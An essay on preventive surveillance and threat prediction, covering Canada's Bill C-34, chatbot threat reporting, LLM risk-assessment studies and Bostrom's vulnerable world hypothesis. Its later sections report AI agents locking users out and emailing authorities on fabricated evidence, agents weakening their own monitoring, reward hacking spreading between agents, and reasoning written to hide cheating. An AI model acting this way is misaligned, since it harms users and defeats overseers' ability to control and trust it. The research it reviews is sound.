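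Anthropic generally tells users when a government requests their data, but not always in an emergency, so a person it has reported may first learn of the report when an officer comes to their door. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet about the August or September threats.

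### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 got most of the attention, but it would also be among the first Canadian laws to put direct safety duties on chatbot operators, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler. The Government of Canada (2026) presented the bill as a way to make companies responsible for "addressing harm before it occurs", which sounds much like a preventive mandate.

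The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would require chatbot services to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. The services would also have to publish plans showing how they meet their obligations. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that the bill would forbid chatbots from posing as humans.

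The emergency measures come closest to preventing violence. According to a guide by refdesk.ca (2026), if a user expresses an intent to commit suicide or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services. The company would therefore have to detect the danger, but the required response is to offer the user help.

The bill doesn't require companies to tell the police. British Columbia had asked for this requirement after Tumbler Ridge, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Sharma said the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, had told her the government wanted guidelines on companies' responsibility to report certain content.

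The bill is not yet law. In late October, the House of Commons had yet to debate it at second reading (Griffin, 2026, *‘Waiting too long’*), and on 19 November, experts were urging MPs to pass it (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*). It would still need to go through the Senate. The new regulator would then take about 18 months to set up (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*), so it is unlikely to start supervising chatbots before 2028.

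### Should companies have to report threats?

Supporters of a duty to report point out that a chatbot company may be the only one that knows about a plan. Each company now decides for itself what to do with that knowledge. OpenAI could change its criteria again, and a competitor could choose to refer nobody. A law would apply one standard to every company, and elected politicians would be answerable for it. Without a law, negligence suits like the one from Tumbler Ridge may create a duty anyway, one case at a time and with no clear threshold.

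Therapists offer a precedent, since many US states expect them to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what they meant and can see them again next week, while a reviewer at a chatbot company has only a transcript and perhaps a few minutes.

US law also requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. This is a limited guide to reporting violence, because a report about violence is usually a prediction about what someone will do. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whatever the user plans to do next, and software can match many of these images to known files.

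OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in six months, which shows how many reports a company can produce when reporting is routine. If a law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless user, they would have a strong incentive to report anything doubtful. Police would have to sort through the reports without access to the rest of each user's history, and could easily miss a real threat. A law could reduce this risk by covering only threats that staff have read and judged credible, and by protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report. But a company could then avoid the duty to report by having staff read less, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

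Privacy critics fear such a standard. It would turn the scanning of private conversations from a company's choice into an obligation to the state. Companies would search the most personal writing of users who have done nothing wrong, without the individual suspicion a warrant normally requires. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effects on rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), already lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A duty to hand conversations to the police would probably make that problem more serious. The monitoring could also spread to new purposes, as the use of licence plate cameras has.

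The main mental health objection is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Many people have violent thoughts that frighten them but that they would never act on. They may tell a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell a doctor. If they read that a woman was arrested after writing in what she considered a diary, they may decide to tell nobody and lose whatever help the chatbot might have given, including advice to see a professional. A police visit can also make things worse for someone who is paranoid or suicidal.

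If this happens on a large scale, the monitoring becomes less useful. A careful attacker can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company is watching. The people who still make threats on ChatGPT or Claude will more often be joking, ranting or unaware that anyone is reading. The share of correct referrals could then fall even if the reviewers are as good as ever.

Nobody seems to have measured how many chatbot users hold back for this reason. Confiding in a chatbot also doesn't always do people good, which weakens the objection. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Alice Carrier, a Canadian woman, her mother alleges that ChatGPT first told Carrier to seek help but later reinforced her distrust of helplines. No court has tested the claim yet. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that chatbots tend to affirm whatever a user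 says, which can be dangerous for someone with delusions. A company could reduce that danger by making its chatbot respond better, without reporting anyone.

These objections are weaker when someone names a victim and claims to have a gun. Most people would want the police to know, and both companies already report such threats to them. The dispute is about the much larger number of ambiguous conversations, like the one reviewers apparently saw in June 2025. For those, Bill C-34's approach of directing the user to crisis services is easier to defend than a police visit, because it does little harm when the prediction is wrong.

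Before deciding whether to make referrals compulsory, Parliament could also require companies to publish what happens to their flags and referrals. This would do little harm to privacy if the figures were anonymous. Without these figures, Parliament could only guess how many harmless people the police would visit under a given reporting threshold.

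## Would more capable AI avoid these failures?

More capable AI could probably avoid some of the failures of police and court tools, especially those caused by too little information, careless records or too few staff. But it can't remove chance from people's lives or turn arrest records into a count of crimes. AI agents also fail in ways that a crime map can't.

### What a language model could add

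The PSA's nine facts come from administrative records, so the score can't reflect a feud or a new job, even if a lawyer mentions it in court. A language model can read about such things. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to analyse written exchanges at a low-security correctional facility, and found signals about reoffending that the facility's standard data lacked.

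A model can also ask questions, such as what a user's violent scene is for. The answer is useful only if an attacker would find it harder to give than an honest user would. Anyone can say "it's for a novel", so seeing the other chapters would help more.

Software could save the data and model version behind every flag, which would have made the Los Angeles police list much easier to audit. But a department that doesn't want an audit can leave the logging off.

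Cheap help is perhaps the most attractive possibility. In the earlier example of 10 million people and 100 future attackers, a $100 welfare call was worth making if the person's risk was at least 0.01 percent. If an automated message offering help cost $5 and worked as well as the call, which is doubtful, the required risk would fall to 0.0005 percent. The average risk in the example is 0.001 percent, so the city should offer help to everyone instead of trying to predict who will attack.

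### Tests of language models

Several studies have compared language models with experts who assess threats. In one, *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one real, disguised case and a checklist for lone-actor terrorism. The model finished in under two minutes, while the two experts took 2.5 and 3 hours. All three agreed on the eight warning behaviours, such as making a direct threat. On ten background characteristics, the experts disagreed with each other about two, and the model disagreed with one or the other about two to four. The study covered only one case, and one of the researchers owns the checklist and earns money from it.

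Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared three criminologists with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on ten invented cases. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did (0.79 against 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated risk higher, averaging 3.4 out of 5 against the experts' 2.8, and gave more weight to past violence. In one case, an expert gave a patient credit for six months of better impulse control, while Claude stressed his history. Because the cases were invented, there were no real outcomes to show whose ratings were more accurate.

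Agreement with experts is a weak test for the same reason. In *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, Riedman describes his doctoral research, in which six language models rated six fictitious threats that 245 police officers had rated earlier. The models' average ratings were within one point of the officers' and varied less. The study doesn't show whether the models or the officers could tell which threats would lead to violence, so Riedman goes too far when he suggests that a model could be the only assessor at a rural school without trained staff. According to CNA (2026), an American research organisation, about 10 percent of the assessed school threats in two large studies resulted in an attack. A better test would give the models old cases like these and compare their ratings with what happened, although in some cases the school will have prevented an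 attack by stepping in.

Consistency is also a drawback when the rule is too rigid. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, a legally irrelevant factor that had swayed the judges. Ignoring sympathy is an advantage in applying settled law, but judges in Virginia who treated youth as a reason for mercy were using discretion the law gave them.

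AI models have done less well when tested against real outcomes. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o and two other models could predict which of 1,000 defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. None did better than COMPAS or untrained people recruited online, and all three predicted too many new offences. Adding a photograph changed their predictions, even though the photographs showed other people and came from a research database. Giving the models COMPAS scores or human judgements as well improved their predictions.

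These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) also found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the variables in one court dataset. Those variables predicted little themselves, so the outcome may have been hard to predict.

Language models may also rank people well by risk but misjudge how large each person's risk is. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested two small models on 31 datasets and found that their stated probabilities were typically off by about 20 percentage points. If an agency sends an officer to everyone above a 10 percent risk, errors that large make the threshold almost meaningless. Developers can correct the probabilities by comparing them with outcomes, but very rare attacks provide too few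 outcomes for this.

### How predictable are people?

The Fragile Families Challenge, which began in 2017 and published its results in 2020, is the best-known test of how well anyone can predict life outcomes. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth, and competing teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the teams submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. The best models were only modestly better than a formula using four variables chosen by an expert.

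To test whether the organizers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. For 31 percent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical, such as height.

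A forecast can score low on this scale and still be useful. In the earlier table of 1,000 people, the top group was ten times as likely to offend as the bottom group, yet that tool would score only about 0.15. Cantrell and colleagues predicted outcomes six years ahead, using standard machine learning and data on only 2,121 families. Many tools in use predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier.

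*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge with much more data, in which teams predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used government records covering about six million.

| | Best model, survey | Best model, government records |
|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 22% | 15% |
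| Sensitivity | 66% | 64% |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |

A language model trained on written descriptions of people's lives did slightly worse than an ordinary model built from decision trees. More data wouldn't have helped much either, because adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains.

The survey did so well largely because it asked people whether they planned to have children, which the government records couldn't show. Chatbot users sometimes reveal their plans too, but people planning an attack usually have a reason to hide it, unlike survey respondents planning to have a baby.

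#### Which errors can more data remove?

Consider a group of people whose files are identical. Let p be the share who will have the predicted event and q the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides squared prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose 20 of 100 men with identical files will be shot, and the model predicts a 30 percent risk for each. The learning error is 0.01, which more training data or a better algorithm could remove. The irreducible error is 0.16, which no algorithm can reduce using the same files.

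New information can reduce irreducible error, because error is irreducible only for a given set of facts, as Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. Suppose an outreach worker knows which 20 of the 100 men are in a feud. If half of those 20 will be shot, compared with 10 of the other 80, adding that knowledge lowers the irreducible error to about 0.14. Fuller records seem to have helped in Britain, where *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* used national conviction data and reported AUCs 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the best earlier tools. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies covered different people.

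Some of the remaining error comes from chance, and some from choices people haven't made yet. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conceiving and carrying a child, and concluded that even a perfect model would miss some births. The limit on predicting violence is harder to estimate. A man who will pull a gun in an argument next March may have no plan today that even the most intrusive system could detect.

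### Better models, same labels

A more capable model trained on arrests will get better at predicting arrests, including those that reflect where police patrol. Asking the model to correct the problem itself might help. Zhang and Coston (2026) tried a version of this with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* In one task, the models wrote code to predict a child's risk of harm. A child welfare agency would want to know the risk if it did nothing, but its records include children it had already helped, who look safer as a result. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency didn't step in.

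Share of responses whose code dealt with the problem, when the researchers gave no hint:

| Setting | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

Once the researchers explained how past decisions had affected the outcomes, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code. More capable models can therefore fix this flaw, but usually only if the person asking already knows about it. People may otherwise miss it. In an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

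The remedy also assumes that caseworkers relied only on facts in the file. If they also relied on things they noticed that weren't in the file, as judges often do, the children they left alone differ from the rest in ways the data don't record. Better code also won't recover crimes that the police never recorded.

### People who know they are being watched

Better detection also gives attackers a reason to change their behaviour. Suppose half the attackers in the example of 10 million people learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag. The system now catches 45 attackers instead of 90, but it still flags about 10,000 harmless people, who had no reason to be careful. Precision falls from 0.9 to about 0.45 percent.

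The most dangerous people may already be good at seeming harmless. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) tested small language models on conversations between sexual predators and their targets. The models made their largest errors when the risk was severe, often because the predator's messages looked innocuous. A more capable model might understand such messages better, but a predator can also use one to write them, so it's not obvious whether detectors or predators would gain more.

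### Agents that contact the authorities

An AI agent with an email account can contact people itself, unlike a crime map. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, described tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the main finding, which is that the model would often act boldly if it could run commands on a computer and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Sometimes it locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

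Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* notes that the companies and evidence were fictitious, and that the model had more freedom than it normally gets. So Claude didn't report any real person. But the tests show that a model may act on fabricated evidence, and someone could plant such evidence to get a rival reported. According to the technology site BGR, Anthropic warned that an agent could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions of this kind. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes tests that researchers have since built, such as SnitchBench and WhistleBench, to measure how often agents report wrongdoing and what makes them do it.

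The best argument for letting agents report crimes is that an agent may be the only witness to a serious one. An employee who was the only witness might feel obliged to call the police. But an employee usually knows the company and can ask a colleague whether there's an innocent explanation, while an agent may see only a few files. The same model also works for many users, so a small tendency to misread evidence could produce many false reports. Having the agent alert a responsible person instead keeps most of the benefit, as long as that person isn't the suspect. OpenAI's process for violent threats works roughly this way, since staff decide on referrals.

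Agents may also interfere with the people supervising them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Many watchers, one mistake

One hope is to have several AI reviewers check every flag. As with human reviewers, this works well only if their mistakes are independent.

The Dutch births challenge offers a rough test of whether several models would catch what one misses. The best model using government records missed 36 percent of the people who had a child. If the top five models had each missed that many independently, all five would have missed about 0.6 percent of these people. In fact, all five missed 21 percent. Some of those births probably couldn't have been predicted from the records, even by a sixth model. Farber's three models also agreed with one another more than the experts did, so a panel of models might share a bias towards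 high ratings.

Those models worked separately. Agents that see each other's work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule. In the first experiments, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

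An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop other agents from cheating. Of the 172 agents who saw the cheats, 59 cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

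Vaid studied programming, not surveillance, and usually planted the first cheat. Cheating on a test is also different from honestly misjudging a threat. Still, if one agent in a team of AI reviewers closes difficult cases without reading them and the system accepts this, others that can see its work may do the same. The obvious precaution is to keep reviewers from seeing each other's decisions until they have made their own. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

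### Can a model's reasons be trusted?

Unlike most risk scores, a language model can explain a flag in plain English. But its explanation may not describe what caused the flag, so it may solve less of the secrecy problem than it seems to.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning includes the real causes of its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a real cause. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, disclosed such hints only 1 to 20 percent of the time. It also cites a 2026 evaluation that rated the reasoning of 12 open models between 40 and 90 percent faithful. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models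 are more faithful than other language models but far from perfect.

A model's explanations seem more reliable when it needs the written steps to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model sometimes keeps writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Explanations could therefore be least reliable for quick judgements, such as whether a short message sounds threatening.

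A sincere explanation may not help much either. In Zhang and Coston's study, when the newer models were given no hint, 57 percent of their child welfare responses acknowledged that past decisions had affected the data, but the accompanying code didn't account for it. Training a model to give better-looking reasons is also unsafe. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers penalized agents whose reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

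An explanation is still useful if it points to evidence a reviewer can check. A quoted message that names a victim and a date, for example, is worrying whatever caused the flag. The danger is that a system could flag one group's ambiguous messages more often and give a plausible reason each time. A reviewer who reads the explanations one at a time wouldn't notice the pattern. An auditor could test for it by changing only the user's name or dialect in a large sample of conversations and counting how often the system's decision to flag changes.

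## Does the risk of catastrophe justify preventive surveillance?

The systems described so far try to prevent harms with a limited number of victims. A future invention might let almost anyone destroy a city or start a pandemic that kills billions. If so, a preventive system might be worth having even if it raised many false alarms and involved surveillance that few people would accept just to prevent burglary.

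The best-known version of this argument is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

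- States can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments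 might have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs.

Ordinary policing would fail in such a world because it relies heavily on deterrence. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred from mass destruction, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss more than 80, each able to destroy a city. If a single attacker could kill billions, police couldn't afford to miss any. For comparison, VioGén's scale for predicting killings flagged 84 percent of the homicides in its test.

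Dissuading would-be attackers wouldn't help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

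This part of the argument concerns individuals and small groups. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, watching citizens would do little good, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse. He proposes stronger global governance to address that danger.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian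 names to remind readers how a government could use such a system.

AI makes the scheme conceivable, since no state could employ enough people to watch everybody. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, it would produce about 2.2 million false alerts a day worldwide, which 44,000 officers could clear by handling 50 each. Officers can also question the wearer, which gives them evidence the software didn't have. The imaginary system is better designed in these respects than many real ones.

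Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But the $140 covers only equipment and running costs. If people valued their lost privacy at $1,000 a year each, the total cost would be about eight times as high.

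Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He doesn't say that the world should build such a system. Maxwell Tabarrok, who criticised the proposal in *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, accepts that Bostrom claims no more than this.

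Bostrom stresses that a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the capability in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

### When the stakes have no upper limit

Under the cost rule from the discussion of false alarms, the probability needed to justify acting on a person is c/(eH), which falls as the harm H grows. For detention, that probability was about 2.1 percent when each attack did $10 million of harm.

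If an attack would kill a billion people and each life is valued at $1 million, the probability required to justify detention falls to about one in 4.8 billion. If the world contains one such attacker, the average person's probability of being the attacker is one in 8 billion, so the rule favours detaining anyone whose risk is more than about 1.7 times the average. A chemistry degree might raise someone's risk that much. If the attack would kill everyone, the threshold falls to one in 38 billion. The average person's risk exceeds that, so the rule favours detaining everyone except people known to be much less dangerous than average.

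In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) connect this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the promised reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds the value of the wallet. They suggest requiring a threat to be plausible before spending serious resources on it. This test would rule out the wizard's offer, but it is less helpful for an engineered pandemic, which is plausible and has an unknown probability.

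Something other than the size of the harm therefore has to limit the rule. For example, people could have a right not to be detained by the state without evidence that they themselves are preparing an attack, however terrible the feared attack. This would sometimes let an attacker go free, and many people who believe in rights would make an exception to save a billion lives. They could still insist on evidence that the danger is real.

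Another possibility is a cap on total errors, such as a limit on how many innocent people the state may detain in a year. The rule applies to each person separately and doesn't limit the total, so it can recommend locking up everybody. Any particular cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but voters can argue about the number, much as they argue about a budget.

Bostrom's example would need such a limit. He says a frightened state might imprison anyone with a greater than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after several cities had been lost, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions milder options, such as barring suspects from dangerous equipment or requiring only suspects to wear the tags.

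### Adding the danger of the system itself

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that someone will use the surveillance system to seize or keep power. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and surveillance prevents 80 percent of it. Suppose also that a permanent takeover by whoever controls the system would be half as bad as the catastrophe. These figures are invented, and the table ignores running costs. Over 50 years:

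| | No surveillance | Surveillance, 0.1% yearly chance of takeover | Surveillance, 0.2% yearly chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Chance of takeover | 0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Expected harm (one catastrophe = 100) | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

Surveillance breaks even when the yearly chance of takeover is about 0.16 percent, or one in 625. It is worthwhile at 0.1 percent and does more harm than good at 0.2 percent, but nobody can estimate the chance of takeover that precisely. The break-even point is also proportional to the risk of catastrophe, so if that risk were ten times smaller, the acceptable chance of takeover would be too.

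A larger catastrophe no longer settles the question if the harm of a takeover grows in proportion. There are good reasons to think it might. In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom himself counted a global surveillance dictatorship that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk, if it were bad enough. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk and reaches a similar conclusion about a stable regime built on AI surveillance.

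Bostrom reasonably replies that the relevant figure is the extra chance of tyranny that the project adds. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and so could even lower that chance. But a state that already has the system would also find it easier to expand its use in a panic.

### No past cases to learn from

Police can check a burglary forecast against thousands of burglaries. Nobody has ever devastated civilization, so developers have no examples on which to train a predictor and no way to measure what share of attackers it would catch. They could measure its false alarms, and they could test it on lesser attacks or on volunteers who pretend to prepare one. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so their records might help too. But all of this would show only how well the system recognises plots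 that somebody has already thought of, and a black ball might require unfamiliar preparations that look like an everyday activity such as cooking.

Years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence that the system works. If the yearly risk without any protection is 0.1 percent, there is a 95 percent chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe, so that outcome is almost as likely under a useless system as under a perfect one. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the system's managers could credit it for each year that passed without one.

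Scholars disagree widely about how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War, even though they all know that none occurred. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it, while other scholars think the danger was always very low.

It is just as hard to tell whether the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more able to cause mass harm, and says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. This is a fair challenge to people who say the danger is already growing, but it is less of a problem for Bostrom, because a black ball could arrive without a trend leading up to it.

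In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that an easy way to destroy the world could exist even though it hasn't happened yet. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of coated magnesium, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire but might learn from chemistry that one spark with a little oxygen could burn everything. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this planet, and he accepts that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual way. His example makes the hypothesis harder to dismiss but doesn't show how likely it is.

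### Could surveillance make the danger worse?

Cremer and Kemp fear what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. They point to the Patriot Act, which the United States passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which is the basis for much of its current surveillance. They argue that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also argue that the states, armies and technology firms most likely to create catastrophic weapons often control the surveillance too. Putting a freedom tag on every citizen therefore wouldn't restrain a government's own weapons laboratory.

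Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish threats, which are usually direct and looming, from risks, which can be distant and uncertain. If states treat every such risk as a security threat, it may be unclear when emergency measures should end. They also ask who would define the "humanity" that the measures protect.

Some of this criticism makes Bostrom sound more enthusiastic than he is. Ćirković defends him in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, saying that he ties the severity of the measures to the size of the threat. But Bostrom's paper devotes far more space to the case for surveillance than to its dangers, which he says are already well known. Hanson objects to this imbalance, arguing that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government in extreme scenarios should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms.

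Ćirković worries that surveillance could create attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist whose suffering under the Cultural Revolution leads her to betray humanity. If oppression radicalises people, surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop, and the state might respond with more surveillance. A novel isn't evidence that this happens often, but when as few as one person in a million may be dangerous, a policy that embitters one more person in a million could double the number of potential attackers.

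Cremer and Kemp would rather restrict dangerous technologies. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he supports avoiding particular lines of research. Cremer and Kemp answer that targeted restraint has worked before, citing a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification that seems to have curtailed research. Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Such a map would be useful, but attackers could also use it to find dangerous technologies.

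### Watching materials instead of people

Another way to prevent a catastrophe is to control what an attacker needs. For example, plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get, which stops most people who might want a nuclear bomb.

DNA synthesis offers a similar opportunity because laboratories can order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need their own machine. He also recommends background checks for staff in some laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

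Suppose companies that sell DNA receive a million orders a year, one of them from an attacker. Screening catches that order and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others, about 10,000. Only about one flag in 10,000 is correct, so a flag would be a terrible basis for arresting anyone. But if each false alarm delays an experiment and costs $200, the total is about $2 million a year, which is little to spend on preventing a pandemic. The companies don't need to guess customers' intentions or watch anyone who isn't buying DNA.

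Screening is also much easier to test than a prediction about people. An inspector can place fake orders for dangerous sequences and count how many get through. This measures sensitivity without waiting for a disaster, although only for sequences already known to be dangerous.

Controls on materials stop working when the ingredients are everywhere, as in the glass-and-battery example. They are also weak if an attacker can buy from a country with laxer rules, owns the equipment, or has legitimate access to a laboratory through work. Bostrom notes that biological security rules still focus on samples of dangerous organisms, while information and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Some of these gaps have narrower remedies than universal surveillance. International standards would help with lax suppliers, and a laboratory can monitor the few people who handle its most dangerous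 materials.

The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest when one person could do enormous harm with things already in most homes. Nobody has shown that this is possible. If someone found a way, controls on materials could not replace surveillance, and Bostrom's point about timing would become very hard to answer.

### Surveillance with built-in limits

Some proposals are meant to make surveillance less dangerous to the people under it. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He thinks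 surveillance could be much improved, since most of it now has little outside oversight, but he doesn't offer a design.

Encryption could prevent a single official from browsing people's videos, but it can't ensure that suspicious behaviour is well defined or stop the parties who hold the keys from agreeing to widen the definition. The safeguard depends on those parties being independent, so it would probably work best in countries that already have independent courts and a free press. In a place like Xinjiang, the same authorities could end up holding all the keys.

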